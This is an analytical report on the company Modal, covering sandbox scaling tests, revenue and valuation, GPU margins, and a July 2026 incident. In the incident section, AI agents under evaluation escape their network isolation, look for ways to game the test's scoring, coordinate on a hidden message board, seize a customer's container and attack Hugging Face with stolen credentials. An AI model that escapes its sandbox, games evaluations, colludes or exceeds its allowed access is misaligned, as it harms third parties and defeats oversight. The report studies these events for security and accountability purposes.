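Modal's own test gave a median start time of less than half a second, much faster than its result in ComputeSDK's test. ComputeSDK doesn't say which of Modal's schedulers it tested. If it tested the old one, the results fit the claim that the new system is much faster. If it tested the new one, Modal's sandboxes started more slowly for an outside customer than in Modal's own test. ComputeSDK's test used twice as many sandboxes as Modal's normal limit of 50,000, so Modal must have either raised the limit or used the new system.

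Northflank reported getting all 100,000 sandboxes running in 24 seconds (Emeni, 2026, *How to scale AI-agent sandboxes for high-concurrency workloads*), and Tensorlake reported taking 35 seconds. Another provider, Runloop, started only 9,766 of 10,000 sandboxes in a smaller test in May, with a median wait of 40 seconds, according to ComputeSDK's *runloop* (2026).

### Five million, or a million on one server

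Weld and Adams say that no other system was designed for such numbers, but Tensorlake advertises five million sandboxes per project. Tensorlake's *How we got to 5,000,000 sandboxes per project* describes a scheduler divided into parts, each with its own group of machines. No two parts control the same machine, so they can't make the conflicting choices that Modal handles with refusals. But one group may be full while another has room, and Tensorlake rebalances the groups only about every 90 seconds.

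It gives a median placement time of 84 milliseconds, far below the 14.1 seconds in the open test. Both figures may be right, since a scheduler that is quick in normal use can still build up a queue when 100,000 requests arrive together. Tensorlake also designed its system for agents that sleep most of the time. Its published speed for tests of up to five million sandboxes is the time to wake one and run a command, and the company doesn't say how many of the five million were awake.

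Northflank's *How to run millions of concurrent AI sandboxes* (Emeni, 2026) recommends dividing the system further, into separate cells that each have their own machines and scheduler. If one cell can safely hold 25,000 sandboxes, a million need 40 cells, plus spares. A failure in one cell would leave the others running. In Modal's design, any scheduling server can use any suitable worker, which makes it easier to use free space but doesn't isolate failures in this way.

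"A million sandboxes" can also refer to sandboxes that are mostly idle. InfoQ's *Fixing the AI Infra Scale Problem by Stuffing 1M Sandboxes* (2026) reports that the head of Unikraft, another infrastructure company, resumed the millionth virtual machine on a single server in about ten milliseconds, presumably while most of the others were suspended. That would suit a service with many users who rarely come back, but a lab that needs a million sandboxes to run tests at the same time still needs thousands of servers.

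### What customers can use

Ordinary customers can run far fewer sandboxes at once than any of these tests suggest. In early December 2026, Modal allowed 250 on its smaller standard plan and 10,000 on the larger one, and negotiated limits with large customers. E2B held 100,000 in the open test, but it limits Pro customers to 1,100 unless they contact its sales team, according to its *How do I increase my concurrency limit?*

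Vercel, which hosts websites and also sells sandboxes, raised its default limit on concurrent sandboxes from 2,000 to 10,000 in August. It also restricts how fast customers can reach that limit. Lienard, Codina Segura and Tuttle (2026) explain in *Vercel Sandbox now supports 10,000 concurrent sandboxes and 5,000 vCPUs per minute* that a customer starts at 150 virtual processors a minute and gains another 500 a minute with continued use. Starting 10,000 sandboxes with one virtual processor each would take six or seven minutes. Limits like these protect a provider from sudden demand and abuse, and don't show what its scheduler could do.

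Modal first offered its new scheduler as an opt-in beta. According to Modal's *V2 Sandboxes*, it later became the default in new versions of the company's software, although sandboxes with GPUs still use the old system. On 10 November a faulty change stopped Modal from creating some of the new sandboxes, and Pingoru's *Some Sandboxes experiencing creation failures* (2026) records that it took 23 minutes to fix. Using many scheduling servers protects Modal when one fails, but a faulty change installed on all of them can still cause failures.

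## July 2026: an OpenAI agent compromises a Modal customer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing took control of a container belonging to one of Modal's customers. They used it as a base to attack Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and datasets. Modal earned much of its revenue by running untrusted code in isolation, so it mattered greatly to the company whether the agents had breached that isolation or found an application that its owner had left open.

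### The break-in, 8 to 13 July

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could attack software. Each agent gets a program with a known vulnerability and has to exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of data, called a flag. OpenAI switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full capabilities. The agents ran in OpenAI's own sandboxes, not Modal's, and were supposed to have no internet access.

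Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and that agents stuck on these began to look for ways to cheat. OpenAI let researchers from the nonprofit evaluator METR examine the agents' records. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from each other shared an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

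They seem mainly to have wanted to find out how the test was scored. By then they had worked out how to produce the flags and could have earned a perfect score by submitting them. But they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had found each one.

The agents reached the internet on 8 July. The next morning, one of them was searching for ExploitGym solutions and found a customer's application on Modal that ran CyberGym, a similar test. According to Modal's *A note on the Hugging Face agent incident*, the customer had left the application open to the internet without a login, and the agent used it to run its own code.

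The agent searched the container for a solution that someone else's test run might have left, but found nothing useful. It kept control of the container. The agents already had a way onto the internet through OpenAI's systems, but METR explains that the container was more convenient. They used it first for online research and later as a staging ground.

Between 11 and 13 July, the agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and gained administrator-level access to parts of its infrastructure. On 12 July, an agent working from the Modal customer's container used access stolen from Hugging Face to download a private 731 MB CyberGym file. Hugging Face locked the agents out on 13 July and, according to METR, contacted Modal to get them out of the customer's container. The agents had been able to use the container for about four days.

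### How Modal's name came out

Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, before anyone had connected it to OpenAI. OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, but neither company mentioned Modal.

Hugging Face then published a detailed timeline. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) dates it to 27 July, while Reuters' *OpenAI rogue agent compromised customer at second tech firm* (2026) dates it to 28 July. Hugging Face wrote that the agents had launched their attack from a sandbox "hosted on a third-party provider's infrastructure", but didn't name the provider. Reuters identified it as Modal on 28 July, citing Bubna and two other people. In an undated note, Modal says the timeline names it, so either Hugging Face added the name later or Modal was imprecise.

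Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported the link to CyberGym a day later, citing a source. Modal declined to comment on the link, but OpenAI confirmed it in August.

### Was Modal hacked?

Several news outlets reported that Modal itself had been breached. Axios called it the second company that OpenAI's agents had hacked. Bubna, a Modal executive, had confirmed that the agents compromised a customer but denied that they compromised the company. The headline of Stanciuc (2026), *OpenAI's rogue agent breached a second company, executive confirms*, overstated what Bubna had confirmed. The headline of Nolan (2026), *The runaway OpenAI models that hacked Hugging Face also breached a customer*, refers only to a customer, but Nolan wrote in the article's first sentence that the agents had breached "a second technology company".

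"Modal's platform was not compromised in any way," Bubna told Axios. Modal added in its note that the agent's code had stayed inside the customer's container and that no other customer's work was affected.

OpenAI's technical report of 26 August supports this. The agent gained full control of the container, but gVisor separated it from the machine's real kernel, and OpenAI wrote that the agent hadn't compromised the underlying platform. This is better evidence than Modal's word alone, because OpenAI had records of what its agents did and had hired the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings. But it isn't fully independent, because OpenAI also quoted Modal's assurance and had reasons to keep the list of hacked companies short. METR describes the container as belonging to a customer, but it wasn't asked to verify OpenAI's account.

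At Hugging Face, the agents took over servers that the company itself ran and stole credentials for its internal systems, whereas at Modal, by every detailed account, they controlled a container that one customer had rented.

In August OpenAI described an agent exploiting a customer's application that required no login, and the description does not include logging in to the customer's Modal account. Early reports had also referred to a compromised "account", which suggested a stolen password. OpenAI had announced in July that its agents used exposed login details to enter four accounts at four services, and a person familiar with the matter told Reuters that Modal was one of the four. TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI agent did more than hack Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the agents used one account to relay traffic and another to store data, and only looked at the other two.

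It is less clear whether the container was a sandbox or an ordinary function. METR calls it a sandbox, but the agent that got in used both terms. If it was a function, the agent may also have been able to use passwords and storage that the customer kept with Modal, which a sandbox can't reach by default. OpenAI reports only that the agent looked around and found nothing helpful.

The incident provides little evidence of how well Modal's isolation would withstand a determined attack by such agents. They wanted an easy way to use the internet, and controlling the container gave them one, so they had little reason to attack gVisor. They were capable of attacking isolation, as agents in OpenAI's research environment showed on 19 July when they used a known Linux flaw to get out of a container and take over the machine beneath it.

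### Keeping code in and keeping strangers out

Suppose a website that teaches programming lets visitors run their exercises in sandboxes on Modal, and one visitor submits a malicious program. If the isolation works, the program can't read another customer's files or take over the machine. But it can use everything the site's owner has made available in the sandbox, including the processor time the owner pays for, the network connection, and any passwords stored there. It could still use the connection to attack a bank, for example.

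Cloud providers are usually responsible for securing the machines and the software that keeps customers apart, while each customer is responsible for deciding who may use its application, which passwords the application holds, and where it may connect. Modal would therefore be at fault if a program escaped from its sandbox and read another customer's files, but the customer is at fault if its application lets strangers run code with no limits on what they do.

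By this standard, the customer was responsible for the July failure. The law firm Lowenstein reaches the same conclusion in *What the latest disclosure means for organizations deploying AI agents*, although it relies on Bubna's account. OpenAI's report suggests that the customer made two mistakes, since the application had no login and contained a flaw that the agent exploited.

The usual division of responsibility between provider and customer is less helpful to an outsider like Hugging Face, which had no control over how Modal's customer set up its application. Hugging Face contacted Modal when it wanted the agents out. A provider can stop a container even when the customer is at fault, and may be easier for a victim to identify and reach than the customer.

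### What a provider can do about an open door

Modal can't simply forbid customers to run strangers' code, because many of them, including Quora, have sold products that do this. Modal's software may also have difficulty distinguishing applications that are open on purpose from those left open by mistake.

Safe defaults help prevent mistakes. Modal states in its note that customers can expose sandboxes to visitors who haven't logged in, but that this is "never the default". Modal describes this customer's application as one that receives code from the internet and passes it to a sandbox, but doesn't say what the default is for such applications. Safe defaults also don't protect customers who want their applications to be open. Modal writes that this application was designed to run code from anyone, so the customer may have left out the login deliberately.

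In the note, published after the incident, Modal recommends that such customers require a login for anything on the public internet, accept connections only from approved addresses, restrict outgoing traffic and treat all input as untrusted. A warning when a customer opens an application to everyone would probably reach more of the people who need it, though some would ignore it.

A login would have stopped the agent from getting in without a password. It might not have kept the agents out for good, since they were skilled at finding passwords that people had accidentally published. On 10 July one of them found 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset. A list of approved addresses would have been harder to get around, and would suit a test that only a few research groups use, though not a website for the general public.

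Modal offers controls on outgoing traffic that would have made the container much less useful to the agents, even after they had taken it over. An application that compiles and tests programs may not need to contact Hugging Face at all. If the customer had allowed only the few connections the application needed, the agents could still have used the processor, but they probably could not have relayed an attack.

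These limits only work if the permitted services can't pass traffic on. OpenAI's agents were under limits like these. Their sandboxes could use an internal service called Artifactory to download software packages, and the agents found flaws in it that let them reach the rest of the internet.

Monitoring is difficult on a platform like Modal. AI developers download models and datasets from Hugging Face all the time, so a container that exchanges a lot of data with it wouldn't stand out. Modal says it provides monitoring controls, but METR's account suggests that neither Modal nor the customer had removed the agents before Hugging Face got in touch. The 24-hour limit on a sandbox's lifetime wouldn't have helped much, because the agents could have come back through the same open application.

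### Passwords that an agent can use but not read

If an agent's password is inside its sandbox, anyone who controls the sandbox can copy the password and use it elsewhere. The July agents did this with credentials they found, and posted them on the message board for hundreds of other agents.

Deutscher describes a Modal feature called Secret Injection, which lets an agent in a sandbox log in to outside applications without seeing the credentials. Systems of this kind usually keep the credentials outside the sandbox and add them to requests on their way out. An intruder that controls the sandbox can send requests but can't steal the credentials, so it loses access when the owner shuts down the sandbox.

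Until then, the intruder can do anything the password allows. If the agent can delete a repository, so can whoever has taken over its sandbox. The owner still has to give each agent as few permissions as possible. Hiding the password wouldn't have prevented the July break-in either, since the OpenAI agent didn't need one.

It isn't clear whether Modal developed Secret Injection in response to the incident. Deutscher mentioned it in October without giving a launch date, so it may predate the incident. In its note, Modal listed only controls it already had and announced no new safeguards.

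### What investigators and California added

Until OpenAI and METR named Modal in August, the public account of the incident came mostly from Bubna's statements. In its two publications, OpenAI added the date of entry and the agent's reason for being there, and confirmed that the application was CyberGym. METR added that Hugging Face had contacted Modal on 13 July, two weeks before Reuters' report.

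On 16 November, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reported that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified.

California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* names two OpenAI organizations as defendants. In its opening paragraphs, which mention Hugging Face but not Modal, Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable" and blames OpenAI for testing dangerous models in a flawed environment. He also alleges that in the weeks before the attack OpenAI missed signs that its agents "were misusing third parties' resources". This could include the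 Modal customer's container, but the agents had taken that over only two days before they broke into Hugging Face. The allegation better fits their use of other people's exposed Hugging Face credentials, which had been going on since May.

There is no known link between the incident and Modal's October funding round. Deutscher's article on the round covers Secret Injection and how it protects against rogue agents, but doesn't mention the July incident.

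## September and October 2026: the terms of the Series D and the revenue behind it

On 23 September 2026, four months after the Series C, Bloomberg reported that Modal was in talks to raise more money. Modal announced the Series D on 14 October. Colliander reports that Bernhardsson gave the details exclusively to the news service Axios Pro, which published them first.

### Who bought the shares

Accel led the round, and Kleiner Perkins invested in Modal for the first time. Six earlier backers also took part: Menlo Ventures, General Catalyst, Redpoint, Lux Capital, Amplify Partners and Bain Capital Ventures. Stanciuc wrote that all of Modal's existing investors took part, which would include smaller shareholders such as Creandum, a Swedish venture firm that Colliander lists among the earlier owners.

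Accel also already owned shares in the company, having bought them in May in the second tranche of the Series C, according to Seetharaman. As lead investor in October, it helped set a price that raised the paper value of those shares, which may have given it less reason to bargain than a newcomer would have had. But if the price was too high, Accel will lose money on its new shares, while its gain on the old ones stays on paper until it sells them. Kleiner Perkins is the only named buyer known to have had no earlier stake, and it accepted a price that Accel had negotiated.

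The investors paid $750 million for 4.8% of Modal. The Series C had raised less than half as much for a larger share, between 7.6% and 14.2%. The new round diluted existing owners only slightly. An employee who held 1% of the company before the round would hold 0.95% afterwards, and at the round's price that stake would be worth $150 million on paper both before and after.

The valuation rose 3.4-fold from May, but the October figure includes the $750 million raised. The share price rose about 3.2-fold, based on the increase from May's $4.65 billion valuation to $15 billion pre-money, if Modal issued no other shares in between. Shares bought in the first tranche of the Series C, at a $2.5 billion valuation, rose to roughly five and a half to six times their original value over a period that Colliander puts at about half a year.

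These calculations assume that the whole $750 million went to Modal. In large private rounds, founders and early employees sometimes sell some of their own shares to the incoming investors, and the company gets none of that money. Modal hasn't said whether anyone did so. If the investors had spent $150 million of the total on existing shares at the same price, they would still own 4.8%, but Modal would have received only $600 million and the pre-money valuation would be $15.15 billion.

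### What Modal plans to do with the money

Deutscher reports that Modal will spend part of the money on new products for reinforcement learning and post-training. After a model has learned from a large general body of data, developers use post-training to make it better at particular tasks or safer to use. Modal had already said when it announced the Series C that it wanted to cover everything from a customer's first fine-tuning to running the finished model.

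Reinforcement learning uses all three of Modal's product lines, so one new training customer can add to the revenue of each.

EconoTimes' *NYSE Names Modal CEO for Live Discussion After $750 Million Round* (2026) notes that Modal didn't give a breakdown, so it is unknown how much will go to these products. Salaries can account for only a small part. The company had more than 200 staff in New York, San Francisco and Stockholm in October, up from more than 120 in May. If each employee cost $500,000 a year (an invented figure), $750 million would pay 200 people for seven and a half years. Modal spends far more on rented machines. To find enough of them, it went from five cloud providers in 2025 to 13 by May 2026 and more than 20 by October.

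The run rate per employee rose from about $2.5 million to about $5 million over the same five months. Few software companies come close to that, but Modal has to pay much of its revenue to the owners of the machines.

Bernhardsson named customers from several fields in the announcement. Cognition, Ramp, Linear and Hebbia build agents that work in the background. Runway generates video, while Physical Intelligence, Generalist AI and 1X train robots. Chai Discovery and Achira search for new drugs, as do scientists who reach Modal through Anthropic's Claude Science. DoorDash's AI platform team uses Modal to take applications from experiment to production. Some of the customers also appeared in the May announcement. Modal hasn't said how much any of them spends.

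### The reported run rates

Modal publishes its revenue run rate only when it announces something, so only a few figures are public. The research firm Sacra fills some of the gaps with its own estimates.

| Date | Reported run rate | Source of the reported figure | Sacra's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | nearly $40 million | The Information | none |
| June 2025 | none | | $90 million |
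| September 2025 | $60 million | Seetharaman | none |
| End of 2025 | none | | $160 million |
| May 2026 | more than $300 million | Modal | $330 million |
| July 2026 | none | | $545 million |
| September 2026 | none | | $825 million |
| October 2026 | more than $1 billion | Bernhardsson | $1 billion |

The first figure has the weakest sourcing, since The Information got it from one person. Modal or its chief executive supplied the others, and no outsider has audited them.

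Sacra's estimate of $90 million for June 2025 doesn't fit the other figures. Revenue would have had to fall by a third over the summer to reach the $60 million of September 2025. Bernhardsson's statement that Modal grew more than fifteenfold in a year also counts against the estimate. If he meant the run rate, and it had only just passed $1 billion, it was at most about $67 million in October 2025, which is close to the September figure and well below Sacra's.

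Sacra's later estimates agree with Modal's announcements but add little evidence, because Sacra doesn't explain its method and anyone could get similar numbers by assuming steady growth between the two public figures. If the run rate grew by the same percentage every month between May and October 2026, it would have been about $540 million at the end of July and between $780 million and $890 million in the second half of September. Sacra's estimates are $545 million and $825 million.

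Modal hasn't explained how it calculates the run rate either, as EconoTimes points out. It could legitimately annualize a day's, a month's or a quarter's revenue, and the choice makes a large difference because the run rate grew by about 27% a month from May to October. If one day's revenue multiplied by 365 came to exactly $1 billion on the day of the announcement, the previous month's revenue multiplied by twelve would give about $890 million, and the previous quarter's multiplied by four about $710 million.

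A short period can also include a temporary rush. At a hypothetical price of 50 cents per million tokens, the trillion tokens that Jev used in its first three days would be $500,000 of revenue. Annualized, that would be $61 million, or 6% of the headline figure, even if most of Jev's users had left by the fourth day. Modal may well have used a full month, which would dilute such a rush, but it didn't specify the period in its announcement.

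### What Modal actually earned

Revenue earned over a period is the average run rate multiplied by the length of the period in years. If the run rate grows by a constant percentage each month from A to B, its average is

(B − A) / ln(B/A),

where ln is the natural logarithm. The average is lower than the midpoint between A and B, because the run rate spends more of the time near its lower end.

Modal's last three reported figures give two stretches:

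- **September 2025 to May 2026, eight months.** The run rate rose from $60 million to $300 million. Its average was 240 / ln 5, or about $149 million, and eight-twelfths of that is $99 million.
- **May to October 2026, five months.** The run rate rose from $300 million to $1 billion. Its average was 700 / ln 3.33, or about $581 million, and five-twelfths of that is $242 million.

Modal therefore earned about $340 million in those 13 months, about 70% of it in the last five. Without the first month, the total for the full year up to the announcement is about $335 million.

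The estimate depends on steady growth within each stretch, which nobody outside Modal can check. But Bernhardsson told Seetharaman in May that coding had driven the business for the previous six months, which suggests that growth was slower in the autumn and faster in the winter. If so, Modal earned less than $340 million. Sacra's estimates imply that it earned more, between about $360 million and $390 million, depending on which day of each month they refer to.

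If the reported figures are accurate and the run rate never fell, Modal earned between $165 million and about $617 million over the period, whether or not growth was steady. The lower limit assumes that the run rate stayed at $60 million until the day of the May announcement, then at $300 million until the day of the October one. The upper limit assumes that each jump came at the very start of its stretch. Even the upper limit is far short of $1 billion.

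Stanciuc's article therefore overstated Modal's yearly revenue, and it made the same mistake with sandboxes, giving their revenue as $300 million "a year". Sacra correctly describes the figure as annualized revenue in its text, but the summary at the top of its profile lists $1.00 billion as Modal's revenue beside the year 2026, which could easily be mistaken for the year's sales. If Modal's revenue held at its October pace through December, its total for the calendar year would be about $525 million.

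### The price per dollar of revenue

Modal's revenue multiples at its last three rounds, using the run rate reported by the time of each announcement, were:

| Round | Post-money valuation | Run rate | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, September 2025 | $1.1 billion | $60 million | 18.3 |
| Series C, May 2026 | $4.65 billion | $300 million | 15.5 |
| Series D, October 2026 | $15.75 billion | $1 billion | 15.75 |

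Between the Series B and the Series D, the valuation rose 14-fold and the run rate almost 17-fold. Investors in October paid about 14% less for each dollar of run rate than Lux Capital and the others had a year earlier, and nearly the same as in May. By this measure, the whole increase in valuation came from revenue growth rather than from investors paying more for the same revenue.

The multiples are approximate because investors agree on a price before the company announces it. Axios (2025) wrote that people had been discussing the Series B for months before it was official. When The Information reported the talks, the latest run rate it knew of was $40 million, from March 2025, and the $1.1 billion valuation was over 27 times that. Investors may have settled the Series D price around the time Bloomberg reported those talks in September, when Sacra's estimate of the run rate was $825 million.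 On that estimate, they paid about 19 times the run rate. The price per dollar of run rate still didn't rise between the two rounds, but it was only roughly "nearly constant".

A multiple also goes out of date quickly when revenue grows this fast. If Modal's run rate grew another 27% in the month after the round, the $15.75 billion valuation would be 12.4 times the new figure.

The valuation did rise relative to revenue earned over the previous twelve months. Modal earned roughly $117 million in the twelve months before the Series C, again assuming steady growth between the reported figures, and about $335 million in the twelve months before the Series D, so the valuations were about 40 and 47 times earned revenue. This multiple moved differently from the run-rate multiple because growth had accelerated, from about 22% a month before May to 27% after it. The faster a company grows, the further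 its run rate exceeds its revenue over the past year. Series D investors were relying more than Series C investors on revenue that Modal had only just begun to receive.

Colliander compares Modal's multiple of 16 with those of listed companies, which often trade at five to eight times revenue, according to the Swedish venture capitalist Pär-Jörgen Pärson. For listed companies, revenue normally means a full year's sales, so Modal's multiple of 47 is the fairer comparison. However, few listed companies more than triple their run rate in five months, and buyers of Modal's shares were paying for such growth to continue for some time. Modal's rival Fireworks (2026) announced a round in July at a similar multiple, about 17.5 times its run rate.

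### Sandboxes grew, and their share shrank

In May, sandboxes brought in more than a third of Modal's revenue. By October, their run rate was $300 million, or 30% of $1 billion. Deutscher's "nearly a third" and Sacra's "roughly 30%" both refer to this ratio.

Sandbox revenue grew even as its share of the total fell. A third of May's $300 million run rate is $100 million, so the sandbox run rate roughly tripled in five months, or grew two and a half times if the share in May was as high as 40%. The run rate of Modal's other products grew faster, from between $180 million and $200 million to about $700 million, or at least three and a half times.

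Sandboxes therefore contributed at most $200 million of the $700 million that Modal added to its run rate between the two rounds. This weakens the idea that Modal had become mainly a sandbox company. EconoTimes cautions that Modal didn't say whether it calculated the sandbox figure the same way as its earlier revenue figures. A difference in method could change the sandbox share by a few percentage points, about as much as it fell.

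The number of sandboxes rose at a similar pace. Customers had started more than a billion of them by May and close to three billion by October. The increase of nearly two billion in 146 days averages almost 160 a second.

Dividing revenue by that count gives a rough idea of how much computing a typical sandbox uses. If sandbox revenue grew steadily from $100 million to $300 million, Modal earned about $76 million from sandboxes in those five months, or just under 4 cents per sandbox started. At the list price, 4 cents pays for one processor core for about 16 minutes, or a quarter of a core for about an hour, not counting memory. The average probably combines very different uses, such as an agent that works for half a day and a training attempt that ends after a few minutes.

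### What Modal didn't disclose

As a private company, Modal doesn't have to publish its profit or loss or its gross margin (the share of revenue left after it pays for the machines), and it hasn't done so. On 27 October the New York Stock Exchange named Bernhardsson as a guest on its interview program NYSE Live, but Modal isn't listed on the exchange. If Modal listed its shares in the United States, it would have to publish audited accounts and disclose any customer that provided 10% or more of its revenue.

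That last figure would help a great deal in judging how secure the $1 billion is. If one customer accounted for 30% of it and moved its work to its own machines, the run rate would fall to $700 million, and the investors would have paid 22.5 times that. If instead a thousand customers each spent $1 million a year, losing one would reduce the run rate by only 0.1%. The long list of names in the announcement is consistent with either case.

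The only public hint of how much of Modal's revenue comes from a single customer is Catanzaro's statement that a major AI lab was running about 100,000 sandboxes at once in the spring. At list price, the lab's bill would be perhaps $31 million a year, a tenth of Modal's October run rate from sandboxes and 3% of its total run rate. The lab was aiming for a million sandboxes, which would raise the bill to $310 million, more than Modal's entire sandbox run rate in October. Even if discounts and idle periods cut that by two-thirds, the lab would account for about a tenth of Modal's revenue.

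## What the valuation assumes: costs, margins and competitors up to December 2026

Modal's profit on GPUs depends on what it pays for an hour (c), what it charges (p), and the share of its paid hours that it manages to sell (u). Its gross margin is

1 − c / (p × u).

Suppose Modal pays $3 an hour and charges $4. If it sells 90% of its hours, it takes in $3.60 for every $3 it spends, a margin of about 17%. At 75% it breaks even. At 60% it takes in $2.40 for every $3 it spends, a margin of −25%.

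Small improvements in u are valuable when the margin is this thin. Selling 95% of the hours instead of 90% would raise the margin from 17% to 21% at the same prices. That is the financial reason for sharing GPUs among many customers and using software to choose which machines to rent.

### The margin at October's prices

Modal now charges $4.29 an hour for an H100. The price it pays is private, but EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two market prices from the week of the Series D. An index of actual deals with neoclouds, companies that specialize in renting out GPUs, stood at $2.74. The median advertised price, from 36 listings by 34 providers, was $3.53.

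| Share of hours sold | Margin if Modal pays $2.74 | Margin if Modal pays $3.53 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29% | 9% |
| 75% | 15% | −10% |
| 60% | −6% | −37% |

Modal would need to sell 64% of its hours to break even with the lower cost and 82% with the higher one. It probably pays less than the advertised price because it is a large buyer, but it rents many machines for less than a day, and providers often charge more for short rentals.

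These margins are for one GPU at list price, and the margin on a real customer could be quite different. Modal gives volume discounts on its Enterprise plan, and a 20% discount would cut the 29% margin in the table to 11%.

Modal also charges separately for the processors and memory that come with a rented GPU machine, which raises its margin. A customer who used all the processors and memory along with eight H100s would pay about $54 an hour, or $6.75 per GPU. At that price, with 90% of hours sold and a cost of $2.74, the margin would be 55%. Most GPU programs need only some of the processors, but Modal can rent out the rest to customers who don't need a GPU.

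Sandboxes may be even more profitable, because Modal charges three times as much for a processor core in a sandbox as in an ordinary function. If Modal had to sell 75% of a core's hours to break even at the ordinary price, 25% would be enough at the sandbox price. But demand for sandboxes is more erratic, and an AI lab that starts 100,000 at once can surely negotiate a lower price.

Sandboxes bring in 30% of revenue, so they could raise the company's overall margin a good deal. If the margin were 60% on sandboxes and 20% on everything else (both figures are invented), the overall margin would be 32%.

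The real figure isn't public, and Modal's closest rivals don't have to publish theirs either. The investors presumably saw Modal's accounts before they bought, so they could judge the price much better than outsiders can.

At a 30% margin, a $1 billion run rate leaves $300 million a year in gross profit to cover salaries, research and everything else. The $15.75 billion valuation is about 52 times that amount. At an 80% margin, which many software companies reach, the valuation would be about 20 times gross profit. Two companies valued at the same multiple of revenue can therefore be valued at very different multiples of gross profit.

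### A year of scarce chips

For most of 2026, GPUs were hard to rent. *The Great GPU Shortage*, published by the research firm SemiAnalysis in April, compared renting a cluster to trying to buy drugs. Parameter, a financial news site, reported in the spring that the rent for an H100 had risen by about 40% since October 2025, from $1.70 to $2.35 an hour, and that buyers of Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, faced waits into the middle of the year.

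Some buyers worried more about getting chips at all than about the price. That month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on a GPU price forecast by the startup Silicon Data. The forecast showed that long contracts weren't always cheaper than renting on demand, because some companies would pay more than the current rate to be sure of having GPUs later.

By October, however, long contracts for whole data centers looked very cheap. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding It Up*, compared contracts by the yearly revenue from one megawatt of computing capacity:

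| Length of commitment | Yearly revenue per megawatt |
|---|---|
| 3 to 6 months (CoreWeave) | about $40 million |
| 3 years (IREN) | over $20 million |
| 5 years (Nscale's average) | $13.45 million |
| 5 years (IREN to Microsoft) | $9.7 million |

Part of this gap is the usual discount for a long commitment. Some of it may also be because customers who signed before prices rose keep the old price.

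A reseller that had signed long contracts before the shortage would have had much cheaper chips than Modal could rent by the day. But it would have had to guess in 2025 how many it needed, and nothing in Modal's revenue figures at the time pointed to a fifteenfold increase.

### Why a shortage can help a reseller

GPU scarcity raises Modal's costs, but also makes it harder for customers to do without Modal. Suppose a startup needs 20 GPUs for a few unpredictable hours a day. When GPUs are plentiful, it can rent them directly for those hours. When they are scarce, providers can insist that customers rent whole machines for a year. The startup can then either reserve far more than it needs or buy by the second from a company like Modal, which already has GPUs in many clouds.

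Modal had expanded its list of suppliers to more than 20 by October, so it is less vulnerable if one runs out or raises its prices. But it could still depend on three or four of them for most of its GPUs.

Modal was also able to charge more for some chips. Between about June and early December, it raised its list price for an H100 by 9%, from $3.95 to $4.29 an hour, and for a B200, a Blackwell chip, by 20%, from $6.25 to $7.49. It lowered its prices for three older, smaller chips, the A10, L4 and T4, by 7% to 10%.

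Modal raised its H100 price by 34 cents an hour. The rent for an H100 rose by 39 cents, from $2.35 an hour in the spring to $2.74 in October, although the two figures may come from indexes that measure different kinds of contract. If Modal's own costs rose by about as much, it passed most of the increase on to its customers, who kept buying.

Higher prices may also have contributed to the reported growth. Bernhardsson wrote in October that usage had tripled since May, while the run rate rose about 3.3-fold. An average price increase of 10% would account for the difference, but both numbers are too rounded to confirm this, and Modal may have introduced some of the new prices after October.

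The limits Modal set on customers' usage suggest that GPUs were harder for it to supply than ordinary processors. Beam, a competitor, reported in late June that Modal's $250-a-month plan allowed 1,000 containers and 50 GPUs at once. By December Modal allowed 10,000 containers on that plan, but still only 50 GPUs. The new scheduler probably explains part of the increase in containers, but it couldn't increase the number of GPUs Modal had available.

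### Signs of a glut in November

The market for Nvidia chips seemed to weaken in late November. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described "a sudden overhang of supply" in the preceding weeks. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic was handing back chips it had rented and that SpaceX had cut the rent for Blackwell chips by nearly 30%, from $15.50 to about $11. He also expected restrictions on Chinese companies to free up more GPUs for American ones.

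These reports cover only a few weeks, and October's H100 rents were still well above those of the spring. But a fall in rents would test Modal's business in a way the shortage didn't. Suppose that H100 rents fell by 30%, from $2.74 to $1.92, and that Modal kept selling 90% of its hours. Three things could happen:

- **Modal keeps its price.** It still charges $4.29, and its margin rises from 29% to 50%. This can't last long if customers can rent the same chip elsewhere for less than half the price.
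- **Modal cuts its price by 30% too.** The margin is still 29%, but the same usage brings in 30% less revenue. Customers would have to use 43% more GPU time just to keep GPU revenue level.
- **Modal has to cut its price but can't cut its costs.** If it had signed long contracts at $2.74 and now had to charge $3.00, it would lose about 1% on its GPU sales.

Short rentals protect Modal from the last of these, but they cost more during a shortage. The share of its capacity on long contracts is therefore as important as its margin, and neither figure is public.

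Cheaper GPUs would probably also increase demand. Companies that can't afford to run a large open model today might do so if prices fell 30%, and some would choose Modal. It is unclear whether they would increase demand by 43%.

### What investors paid for rivals

Investors were paying similar prices for other companies that run AI models for their customers. Fireworks, which raised money in July 2026, had about the same run rate as Modal, just over $1 billion, and a valuation of $17.5 billion, or 11% more. The others had grown quickly in value as well:

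| Company | Earlier valuation | Latest valuation | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal | $4.65 billion (May 2026) | $15.75 billion (October 2026) | 3.4-fold |
| Baseten | $13 billion (June 2026) | $30 billion (December 2026) | 2.3-fold |
| Fal | $8 billion (about April 2026) | $16 billion (November 2026) | 2-fold |

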